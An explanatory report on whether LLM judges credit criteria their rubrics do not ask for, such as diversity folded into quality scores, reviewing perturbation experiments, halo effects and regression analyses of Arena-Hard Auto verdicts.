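# Whether LLM judges credit criteria they were not asked to score, such as diversity folded into a quality rating

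## What an LLM judge is asked to score, and how diversity can enter the score

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts written by other models or by people. Developers use LLM judges because human ratings are slow and expensive, and open-ended tasks such as story writing have no answer key for a program to check against. They use the scores to rank chatbots on leaderboards and as preference labels for training, and researchers often rely on them to decide which of two text-generation methods to recommend. The scores can also depend on properties that the judge's instructions don't mention, of which length is the best known and diversity is less studied. If a judge told to rate quality also gives credit for variety, a method that only makes a model's outputs more varied will appear to make them better.

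### Judges and rubrics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the procedure as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where E is the evaluation that the model P produces from the material x combined with a context C, usually a prompt template. A criterion can therefore affect the score either because someone wrote it into C or because the model learned it in training.

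The rubric is the part of C that specifies which criteria the judge should score and on what scale. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judge's task. With a holistic rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict; with an analytic rubric, a separate score on each dimension; and with an atomic rubric, answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. They consider holistic rubrics a precursor of true rubrics, and they classify MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built, as holistic. An entry for a single criterion can be very short, as in the sample from *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), where the judge rates a response's creativity from 0 (unoriginal or formulaic text) to 5 (unique and engaging ideas).

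A judge can score several criteria jointly, in one call, or in isolation, with a separate call for each. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) includes a joint scoring prompt that has the judge rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses isolated scoring. Its template has a slot for one metric and its definition, and requires the judge to support its score with a short excerpt from the text. Joint scoring takes fewer calls, but the judge produces each score with the earlier ones in its context, which is one way a halo can arise (correlation among the scores beyond what the texts justify).

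### One text, two texts or a set

Setups also differ in how much the judge reads. Zheng and colleagues distinguish single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer, from pairwise comparison, in which it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Single-answer grading is easier to scale up because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but pairwise comparison picks up smaller differences. When researchers use either setup to compare two generation methods (sampling rules, prompting techniques or training procedures), the judge normally reads no more than one output from each method at a time.

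Rating a set of responses is a different task from rating a single response. In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) had their judge rate quality one response at a time, but diversity on sets of ten responses to the same prompt. The judge in *RISE-RL* (2026) sees two whole sets side by side. Its prompt instructs it to give no credit for swapped names or synonyms and to assess diversity independently of average writing quality, but invalid responses must not count in a set's favour.

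### Three properties that share a name

"Diversity" can mean at least three things in this literature, and a judge's access to them differs.

Within-text variety is how varied the words, sentences or ideas are inside one output. The judge prompt in *Beyond Temperature* (2026) uses "diversity" in this sense, to cover whether a single continuation offers rich information, avoids excessive repetition and varies its vocabulary and sentence structure.

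Set diversity is how much several outputs for the same prompt differ from one another. Novelty is how far one output departs from a reference set of usual outputs. Chen and colleagues give both a formula, along with one for quality. Let d(y, y′) be the dissimilarity of two texts, μ(y) the usefulness of a text for its prompt, and R a set of reference responses from an ordinary model. Then, averaged over prompts:

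- quality = E[μ(y)], the expected usefulness of one output;
- set diversity = E[d(y, y′)], the expected distance between two independent outputs for the same prompt;
- novelty = E[min d(y, r) over r in R], the expected distance from an output to its nearest reference.

A model's output can have one of these properties and entirely lack another. For example, a model that answers every request for a poem with the same richly worded sonnet has high within-text variety but no set diversity. If the reference poems are all limericks, each copy of the sonnet is also novel relative to them.

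After post-training, a model's stories can become much more similar in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through the training stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant, sampling 16 outputs per prompt at each stage. On story prompts, the average distance in meaning between outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the "Think" line of models, while a measure of lexical diversity, which counts distinct word sequences, rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

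What the judge can detect depends on the setup:

| What the judge reads | Within-text variety | Novelty | Set diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | Yes | Only against its own sense of what is usual | No |
| Two outputs, one from each method | Yes | As above, plus the contrast between the two | No |
| One output and a reference set | Yes | Yes | No |
| A whole set of outputs | Yes | Only against its own sense of what is usual, unless it also has references | Yes |

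Ten stories that would each earn 4 out of 5 have an average score of 4, whether they are all different or all the same story. A judge that reads one output at a time cannot directly reward or punish the diversity of the set. If its scores still rise with set diversity, the cause must be some feature of the individual texts, such as a rarer word, a less predictable plot, or an opening that other samples do not share. The stories that Karouzos and colleagues collected are consistent with this. An LLM judge preferred the narrowed models to the original in more than 97% of pairwise comparisons, and nothing in a pair of stories would have shown that the winning model's other stories were so alike.

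In work on LLM judges, "diversity bias" usually means bias towards social groups, not a preference for varied prose. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of twelve judge biases, uses the term this way. Its test tells the judge that, for instance, a homosexual or HIV-positive person wrote one of the answers, then checks whether the verdict changes. Gu and colleagues define the term the same way. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also files gender and race bias under "diversity bias", and the diversity probe in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) attaches the name of a social group to one of two answers. None of these tests measures whether a judge over-rewards varied prose.

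### Why a quality score might rise with diversity

Suppose a new method makes a model's outputs more diverse, and an LLM judge also rates their quality higher. This has three possible explanations, and only one counts against the judge.

The varied outputs may actually be better, since a method that gets a model away from stock phrases and repeated sentences could well improve its stories. A judge that notices the improvement would be right to rate them higher. Gu and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in self-preference bias. When GPT-4 rates its own answers above those of the weaker GPT-3.5, it may be favouring itself or correctly recognising the better text.

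The evaluator's definition of "quality" may also already include variety. Common default prompts make this plausible. The MT-Bench prompts for pairwise comparison and single-answer grading both instruct the judge to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" and then give one overall result. The pairwise prompt includes warnings against being swayed by answer order, length or the assistants' names, but none about variety. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes Arena-Hard, a later benchmark that compares chatbots on difficult prompts, in which the judge is instructed to consider "creativity and novelty" when needed. A judge that follows either instruction and gives an inventive answer a higher score is crediting something it was asked to credit, so a researcher who later reads the total as quality without variety is misinterpreting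 it.

The practical effect of the creativity line is hard to determine. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) replaced Arena-Hard's criteria with a set that puts accuracy first, and kept both models' answers to 500 prompts unchanged. The overall score moved by half a point out of 100, which is within the margin of error. The outcome changed on 26.9% of individual prompts, about 6.7 percentage points more than expected from reruns of the two unchanged setups. But the new criteria changed several instructions at once. The prompts were also all coding or mathematics problems, where creativity is presumably seldom "needed", so the result tells us little about fiction.

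Some evaluators guard against the overlap between quality and diversity. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) studies machine-generated research ideas. People's overall rating of an idea was the mean of its coherence, feasibility, novelty and promise scores, and the main measure combined quality with the diversity of the ideas. To avoid counting diversity twice, the paper recomputed quality without novelty. Its method still came first, with a combined score of 0.841 against 0.729 for the runner-up. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) never merges the two scores, because it treats good individual outputs and a varied distribution as separate requirements.

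The remaining explanation is that the judge adds credit nobody asked for. Variety is then an unrequested criterion, a property that moves the score although the rubric does not ask for it. This is the only one of the three that is a fault of the judge. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Users have expectations that they never write down, and a judge that honours one of those departs from the rubric without obviously doing harm.)

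An experiment on answer length gives good evidence that LLM judges can credit something they were not asked to score. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists, had GPT-4 rephrase the list items without adding information, and inserted the rephrased items before the originals. Two of the judges they tested in 2023, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, rated the padded version better 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. No sensible reading of "quality" includes saying everything twice, so neither innocent explanation applies. The padded answers were also more repetitive than the originals, so a judge that prefers longer answers can end up favoring less varied text.

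### The confounding, with numbers

A simple model shows why the final score cannot settle the matter. Let "quality" mean whatever the rubric asks for, and suppose that

score = quality + λ × diversity + noise,

where λ (lambda) is the unrequested credit that the judge gives per unit of diversity. For a judge that reads single outputs, "diversity" has to stand for the visible features that go with it. Average the scores of two methods over many prompts, subtract one average from the other, and the noise mostly cancels:

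measured gap = true quality gap + λ × diversity gap.

Say a plain method has a true quality of 7.0 on a ten-point scale and a diversity of 0.2, and a varied method has a true quality of 6.8 and a diversity of 0.6. The varied method is slightly worse. What the evaluator measures depends on λ:

| λ | Score of plain method | Score of varied method | Measured gap (varied minus plain) |
|---|---|---|---|
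| 0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| +1 | 7.2 | 7.4 | +0.2 |
| −1 | 6.8 | 6.2 | −0.6 |

With λ at +1, the worse method wins. With λ at −1, which would describe a judge that marks down unfamiliar text, a small deficit looks three times its real size. The model allows λ to be negative, and a negative value would hide real improvements in methods that raise diversity. Averaging over more prompts reduces the noise but does not change the λ term.

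Published results leave the same room for interpretation. *One Model, Many Modes*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes a method that rotates among system prompts (standing instructions to the model) chosen to vary its answers. Averaged over twelve combinations of model and task, the method raised judged diversity from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale, while judged quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. These averages fit three readings equally well. If λ is zero, the method lowers quality by 0.42 points. If the judge gives 0.1 points of unrequested credit per point of diversity, the true drop is about 0.57. If the judge takes away 0.28 points per point of diversity, the method does not lower quality.

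Even the diversity gap in the formula is uncertain. When Chen and colleagues had five LLM judges rescore one batch of outputs, the judges agreed least on diversity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.39 for diversity, 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty. On average, their main judge rated diversity between 0.62 and 1.16 points higher than each of the other four did. This disagreement affects any estimate of λ, because λ is the credit given per unit of diversity and the size of that unit varies between judges.

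An evaluator needs information beyond the quality score to separate the effect of diversity from that of quality. A statistical correction can provide some of that information if there is a trustworthy measure of diversity to correct for. A more direct method is to change one property of a text, keep the rest the same, and see which scores change.

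## Damaging one aspect of a text and checking the other scores

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), Hu, Gao and colleagues applied this method to LLM judges. They took good texts, damaged one aspect of each, such as its grammar or its factual accuracy, and checked whether the scores for the other aspects stayed where they were. (NLG stands for natural language generation.)

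They had noticed a problem in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that experts had rated for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source article. When GPT-3.5 rated the same summaries, most of the correlations between its four scores were much higher than those between the experts' scores. Some of its scores correlated better with the experts' ratings of a different aspect than with their ratings of the same one. GPT-4 agreed with the experts more closely (an average correlation of 0.63, against 0.52 for GPT-3.5), but its four scores seemed even more strongly correlated with one another.

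This looks like a halo effect, since both sets of scores are for the same summaries. But noise could explain part of the difference, because random error weakens correlations, and averaging 20 ratings per summary, as Hu and colleagues did for GPT-3.5, removes much of that error. Editing the texts gives firmer evidence.

### Eleven aspects and eighteen edits

The experiment uses a tree of 11 common aspects of quality. Overall quality, at the top, splits into readability and adequacy (how well the text matches what the task needs from the source). Readability covers simplicity, coherence and fluency, and fluency includes grammaticality. Adequacy covers informativeness and faithfulness. Faithfulness splits into non-contradiction (nothing conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (nothing goes beyond what the source can confirm).

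Each of the 18 edits should lower the score for its target aspect and for every aspect above it in the tree, and leave the rest alone. For a judge M, an edit p and a criterion c, the measured quantity is

drop(p, c) = average over texts x of [M(x, c) − M(p(x), c)].

A judge that scores each criterion independently would clearly lower its scores for the affected aspects and leave all the others unchanged.

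Hu and colleagues used 1,000 texts: news summaries, chat summaries, paraphrases, and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 wrote or polished most of the originals so that they would be good enough for an edit to make them worse. It also made 14 of the 18 kinds of edit, working from hand-written examples, while the other four used simple rules. The judge wrote a short analysis and then gave a score from 1 to 5. It did this ten times, and the final score was the average.

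One of the texts summarizes a chat in which Josh wants to buy a tablet, Brian recommends brands other than Apple, and Josh plans to call Brian after work. The spelling edit turns "wants" into "wantts" and "cheaper" into "cheapr". The scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality should fall, but the facts are unchanged, so the judge has no reason to rate the summary as less consistent with the chat. A different edit makes Apple Brian's favorite brand, which contradicts the chat but doesn't affect the grammar.

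The table shows GPT-3.5's average drops over all 1,000 texts for these two edits and four others, with each edit's target in brackets.

| Edit | Grammaticality | Fluency | Simplicity | Coherence | Non-contradiction | Non-hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes (grammaticality) | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Conflicting fact (non-contradiction) | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.54 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.09 |
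| Unsupported detail (non-hallucination) | 0.41 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 | 0.39 |
| Uncommon phrases (simplicity) | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Reordered sentences (coherence) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Repetition (fluency) | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Misspellings lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22 points, a third as much as they lowered the grammaticality score. False facts lowered grammaticality by 2.78 points, three quarters as much as they lowered non-contradiction, although the judge's instructions defined grammaticality as correctness "regardless of its content and meaning".

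Some kinds of damage barely lowered the scores. Reordering the sentences makes the Josh summary open with a plan to talk about "it" before the reader knows what "it" is, but edits of this kind lowered coherence scores by only 0.15 points. Deleting a sentence lowered informativeness scores by 0.11 points.

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4, on a fifth of the texts, and it detected damage better than GPT-3.5. Deleting a sentence lowered the overall score GPT-4 gave by 0.77 points, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4, the judge that agreed best with people on SummEval, was worse than GPT-3.5 at keeping the scores for unaffected aspects unchanged, especially after edits to grammar or facts. Prometheus, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both counts and barely distinguished the aspects.

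Each call in this experiment scored a single aspect, so joint scoring can't have caused the spillover. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the experiment as one of its reasons for judging one criterion at a time, but doing so evidently did not prevent spillover here.

### More detailed definitions

Defining the criteria in more detail helped only a little. Hu and colleagues wrote five versions of each definition, from little more than the term itself to a description of every score level, and GPT-3.5's scores dropped by almost the same amount under all five. Scores for different aspects were most alike when the judge had only the term. Even when the criterion was left empty or replaced with the single word "Aspect", the judge still gave much lower scores for bad grammar and contradictions. Hu and colleagues conclude that these are default grading habits, which apply whatever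 the rubric says.

They also told the judge to rely only on the stated criterion, but the improvements were slight and unstable. Having it list the relevant errors first, or check its own verdict against the criterion, had no generally significant effect. If variety behaves like grammar in this respect, neither leaving it out of a rubric nor telling the judge to ignore it will keep it out of the score.

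Later work on rubric wording is consistent with these findings. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper of similar name, kept 1,000 medical conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been imperfect. More detailed instructions may still be useful for consistency. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that they tend to make a judge's scores steadier when the prompt changes, though steady scores can still mix criteria.

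### The repetition edit

Of the 18 edits, repetition is the most closely related to variety within a text. In the Josh summary, "choose" becomes "choose and make the selection of", and "call" becomes "call and ring up". The definition of fluency given to the judge requires non-repetitive sentences and lists duplication as a fault, so a judge following the rubric should lower the fluency score. Readability and overall quality scores should fall too.

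GPT-3.5 lowered fluency by 0.20 points and overall quality by 0.10. Simplicity fell by 0.27 and non-hallucination by 0.24, both more than fluency, the aspect the edit was meant to damage. One would expect this from a judge that confuses its criteria, but I would not rely much on differences of a few hundredths of a point. More clearly, GPT-3.5 hardly detected the repetition, and a judge that misses a fault can't lower other scores because of it. GPT-4 reacted somewhat more, with a drop of 0.37 in its overall score, but this was still its second-smallest reaction to any of the 18 edits. The human annotators also let the repetition pass, and Hu and colleagues learned from discussing it with them that such repetition is common and easy to overlook.

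The edit is also an imperfect stand-in for low variety. It adds a paraphrase of what the text already says, so the ideas become more repetitive while the vocabulary grows. It also makes the text longer, and some judges score longer texts higher.

The whole experiment is also limited because the original texts scored around 5 out of 5 on every aspect, which left scores room to fall but almost none to rise. It can therefore detect a judge that marks a text down for the wrong reason, but not one that gives a varied text extra credit, which is the case that matters most for methods that raise diversity. This limit also applies to the uncommon-phrases edit, which replaces "buy" with "procure" and so makes the wording slightly more novel. GPT-3.5 took 0.80 points off simplicity, as the rubric requires, and 0.10 off overall quality, but the ceiling would have hidden any extra credit it gave for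 the rarer words.

### Whether an edit can damage only one aspect

Spillover counts against the judge only if the edit left the other aspects intact, and often it can't have done so completely. The unsupported-detail edit lengthens sentences by inserting clauses about Brian's expertise and the tablet's display, so some of the 1.10-point drop in simplicity is probably deserved. Swapping neighbouring words ("wants to buy a and tablet") can make a sentence hard to follow, which plausibly hurts coherence. The clearest evidence is how the grammaticality score changes when false facts are introduced, because naming the wrong brand doesn't make a sentence less grammatical.

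Hu and colleagues checked their expectations against human judgment. Forty annotators compared original and edited texts side by side and decided which was better on a given aspect. Their pooled verdicts matched the tree's predictions for 94.4% of the combinations of edit and aspect when they were given detailed definitions, and for 76.8% when they were given bare terms. But the annotators saw edits of only four source texts, one from each dataset, so the result supports the general plan of the edits more than the 18,000 individual edited texts. The annotators also disagreed with the plan in places, judging that all three edits aimed at non-contradiction also damaged non-hallucination, which the tree treats as separate.

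Whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. A change of register, for example, should not affect a rating of how well a claim fits its evidence, but should affect a rating of tone (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Judge Should Know What Changed*). Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits ought to change the verdict, then measured how often a judge's verdict stayed the same after a harmless edit and how often it changed after a relevant one. For seven judges assessing whether scientific claims overreached their evidence, the rates were 0.945 and 0.319. A judge that always returned the same verdict would get 1 and 0. Stable scores therefore don't prove that a judge separates its criteria, and neither do GPT-3.5's small reactions to repetition. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, requires every edit to come with a stated expected effect and a way of validating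 it.

### Tests on newer judges

*Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls halo in a judge that applies several criteria "criteria entanglement". Unlike Hu and colleagues' test, this one tries to raise scores. A model edited each role-play dialogue to improve "storyline quality" while leaving three other dimensions alone. An attack succeeded if the judge's score rose by at least 10 points for role-play or 0.5 for creative writing. Some unedited texts also passed the threshold, so the results are best compared with that baseline.

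| Judge | Writing, unedited | Writing, edited | Role-play, unedited | Role-play, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

The success rate rose for every judge in creative writing and for four of the five in role-play. Li and colleagues attribute the milder effect in role-play to a rubric that scores each dimension independently.

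I doubt that these figures measure entanglement. The role-play edit removes redundant dialogue and repeated phrases, which the rubric lists as grounds for deducting points, so a higher score may be the correct response to a better text. Showing entanglement would require the three protected scores to rise as well, and the published success rates don't report those scores separately. The result does show that judges can reward an edit that reduces repetition when the rubric penalizes repetition.

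*Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) comes closer to the original design. It used radiology reports with errors of known types and checked whether eight LLM evaluators named those types correctly. The evaluators were better at spotting errors of location, severity and negation than errors of terminology. Before further training, one small model, Qwen3-8B, was strongly biased towards labelling errors as "location".

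*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) revisits SummEval most directly. It used two open models of about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with one criterion per call. For each pair of criteria, it calculated Krippendorff's alpha, treating the two sets of scores as if they came from two raters. The average was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen, 0.05 for the experts and 0.45 for crowd workers who had rated the same summaries. By this measure, the newer judges separate the four criteria about as sharply as experts do, though they group them differently. The experts' fluency scores tended to agree with their consistency scores (0.43), whereas Gemma's fluency scores tended to agree with its coherence scores (0.53) and disagree with its consistency scores (−0.42).

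We can't tell from this whether halo has shrunk since GPT-3.5, because alpha drops when two sets of scores sit at different levels, even if they rise and fall together, whereas the Pearson correlations that Hu and colleagues used ignore the level. The levels did differ. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, and Gemma agreed with the expert rating on only 13%, usually because it scored lower. Scoring fluency this harshly would by itself reduce alpha for pairs that include it.

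Haldar and colleagues also looked inside the models for features (recurring patterns of internal activity) that were more active on summaries the experts had rated well, or on those they had rated badly. When they compared the features from two random halves of the data for a single criterion, the overlap was 0.86 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen. Between two different criteria, it was 0.62 for Gemma and 0.40 for Qwen. This is some evidence that the models represent the criteria separately. However, the features were selected using the experts' ratings, which differ between criteria, so the selected features would differ somewhat even if the model processed every summary identically under all four rubrics.

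None of these newer studies repeats the full set of 18 edits and 11 scores. It is an open question whether a current judge would still lower a text's grammar score because of a false fact. Testing this would take little effort, since Hu and colleagues released their edited texts and prompts.

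## Arena-Hard Auto: an overall verdict compared with its five criteria

When a judge gives both separate scores and an overall verdict, researchers can check whether the verdict follows from the scores without editing any texts. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, ran this check on Arena-Hard Auto, the automated form of the chatbot benchmark whose "creativity and novelty" instruction came up earlier. They gave the judges a rubric with five criteria, and for one judge, the five scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in the verdict. Something outside the rubric may account for the rest, but more mundane explanations are also possible.

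### The rubric and the regression

The judge compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt. In a single call, it compares the two on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considers how much each criterion should count for the task, and then gives an overall verdict. Each of the six judgments is one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which Feuer and colleagues convert to a number from 1 to 5. The judge's prompt also tells it to use no other criteria, to keep the five criteria separate, and to call a tie when in doubt.

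Variety is on the list here too, since the style criterion calls for "a diverse vocabulary and sentence structure" and for creativity.

Schematic adherence measures how well the five scores predict the verdict. Let o be the overall verdict on one comparison and f₁ to f₅ its criterion scores. A linear regression finds the fixed weights β that bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual verdicts:

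o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where ε is the part of the verdict that the scores fail to predict. A polynomial regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, 15 more terms in all:

o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σ βⱼₗfⱼfₗ + ε, with the last sum over pairs j < l.

The squared terms let a very bad score count disproportionately, and the product terms let one criterion matter more when another is high or low.

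R² is the share of the variation in the verdicts that the regression accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average verdict).

Suppose four verdicts are 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the regression predicts 2, 2, 4 and 4. The average verdict is 3, so the squared distances from it add up to 8. The squared prediction errors add up to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and an R² of 0 means the scores predict no better than guessing the average every time. Schematic adherence is the larger of the linear and polynomial R², and the unexplained variance is 1 minus that value.

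### How much the scores explained

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges, none of them a current model. They ran two of them both with and without reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering. The ranges in the table cover two different groups of chatbots.

| Judge | Unexplained | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.703 | 0.738 |
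| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

Adding polynomial terms never raised R² by more than 0.04, so simple curves and pairwise interactions explain little of what the linear model missed. Feuer and colleagues report an average unexplained share of about 55%, but they seem to have included the final ranking's 0%. The eight judge runs alone average about 61%.

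The scores for most pairs of criteria were also closely correlated, with a rank correlation above 0.93 when averaged over the four judges. Rank correlation compares orderings and ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Feuer and colleagues conclude that supposedly distinct criteria behave interchangeably.

Some of this correlation may reflect real differences between the answers. The chatbots in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M is probably worse on correctness, completeness and style, so even a judge with no halo effect would score it lower on all three. Measuring the halo effect would require knowing how strongly the qualities themselves are correlated in these answers.

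### What the ranking hides

Most readers of a benchmark see only the ranking. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counting a "much better" three times as heavily as a "better", and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. This model gives each chatbot a single strength s, and the difference in strength determines the chance of winning:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_a − s_b))).

Elo ratings, best known from chess, express the same kind of strength on a different scale. When Feuer and colleagues ran their regressions on the final rankings, the linear R² was 0.998 and the polynomial R² was 1.000. They argue that the ranking makes the judgments look far more orderly than they are. A single strength per chatbot also cannot represent circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

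The high R² is weak evidence that the judge followed the rubric. Averaging alone would raise it. If each verdict had a random error of about one point, the average over 500 prompts would typically be off by only 0.04. Also, if the polynomial regression used one data point per chatbot, it could fit almost any ranking exactly, because it has 21 coefficients and the first group has only about a dozen chatbots.

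Averaging reduces random error, so a ranking can be sound even when single verdicts are noisy. But any consistent credit for variety (the λ of the earlier model) raises the chatbot's estimated strength, and the ranking looks just as stable.

### Style and the overall verdict

In an earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used almost the same rubric, without the step in which the judge considers the weights. They compared each chatbot's overall score with its score on each criterion, using four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They conclude that judges reweight the listed criteria, favouring style and completeness and giving conciseness almost no weight.

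This need not conflict with the 26% unexplained variance for GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the four judges in 2024. The 0.999 correlation compares whole chatbots after averaging, while the 26% applies to single comparisons.

A correlation of 0.999 does not show that style decided the verdict either, because a judge that favors an answer for other reasons may also rate its style highly. The same paper includes a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie a larger number of scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one dimension, with loadings between 0.80 and 0.84, so the style score may partly reflect the judge's general impression of the answer.

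The researchers also edited answers, which gives better evidence about cause. A model rewrote the highest-scoring chatbot's answers in several ways, and GPT-4o-mini judged them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the chatbot's score by 96%, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63%. The researchers also inserted one wrong fact into each answer by hand, which lowered the score by only 13%. The edit closest to this report's question, using as few different words as possible, lowered it by 8%.

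At face value, then, vocabulary has a small effect on the verdict, even when the rubric includes diverse vocabulary. But the edit may have been weak. In the published sample, the original says twice that the chatbot "receives" a question, while the supposedly less varied version uses "gets" and then "receives". A stronger edit might have had a larger effect. Even a large effect, though, would not have shown that the judge credited a criterion it was not asked to score, because diverse vocabulary was in the rubric.

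### What the unexplained variance could be

A third paper from the same group, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes the unexplained variance to factors outside the rubric and calls it "implicit bias". It converts this variance into a sensitivity, S = √(1 − R²), which is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The paper's method then shrinks the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size will rarely move the results by more than a chosen tolerance.

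Overestimating the bias does little harm for that purpose, since it only makes the protection more cautious. But the evidence does not establish that "implicit bias" is why the verdicts differ from the scores. Random noise would also lower R², and so would a regression that misdescribes how the judge combines its scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* does not separate these two explanations from the possibility that the judge used a criterion it was not asked to score.

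Noise is large enough to matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score the same answers 50 times and estimated that measurement error made up about 42% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's. These percentages don't carry over directly, because the judges scored single answers instead of comparing pairs. Also, noise lowers R² only if it comes between the criterion scores and the verdict, not if it moves them together. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar ran their judges five times to measure this kind of variation, but they included it in the bias estimate instead of subtracting it.

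*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores differed two to four times as much between its three judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so noise alone does not explain their disagreement. Some of the difference between judges was in strictness, with one averaging 0.898 on faithfulness to a source and another 0.823. A constant difference like this would change only β₀ in the regression, not R².

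Missing scores also add some noise. When a program could not find a score in the judge's reply, Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie. This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the two groups of chatbots, and for a third of GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety scores. But missing scores do not seem to be the main cause of the unexplained variance, since QwQ-32B's variance stayed at about 60% unexplained even though its failure rate fell from 5.2% in one group to 0.8% in the other.

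The regression may also fit badly because it uses the same weights for every prompt, although the judge is told to choose weights that suit the task. A judge could follow the rubric perfectly by scoring only correctness on coding prompts and only style on story prompts. If there are equal numbers of each prompt type, and correctness and style vary equally and are unrelated, the best fixed weights are one half each and R² is only 0.5. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar say that no weighting of the criteria could capture a judge's departures from its rubric, but in this example separate weights for each prompt type would explain all the variance.

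This explanation depends on how closely the criteria are correlated. If the two scores in the example have a correlation of r, R² becomes (1 + r)/2. At r = 0.93 it is about 0.97, because the choice of weights hardly matters when the scores are so similar. So changing weights cannot explain much of the missing variance if the correlations above 0.93 hold for single comparisons, but they could explain a good deal if those correlations hold only for chatbots' average scores. The factor analysis of GPT-4o's judgments leaves some room for this explanation. It implies correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 among correctness, completeness and style, but conciseness had a weak negative relationship with completeness and style. If a judge gave weight to conciseness on some prompts and not on others, a regression with fixed weights would make its verdicts look erratic.

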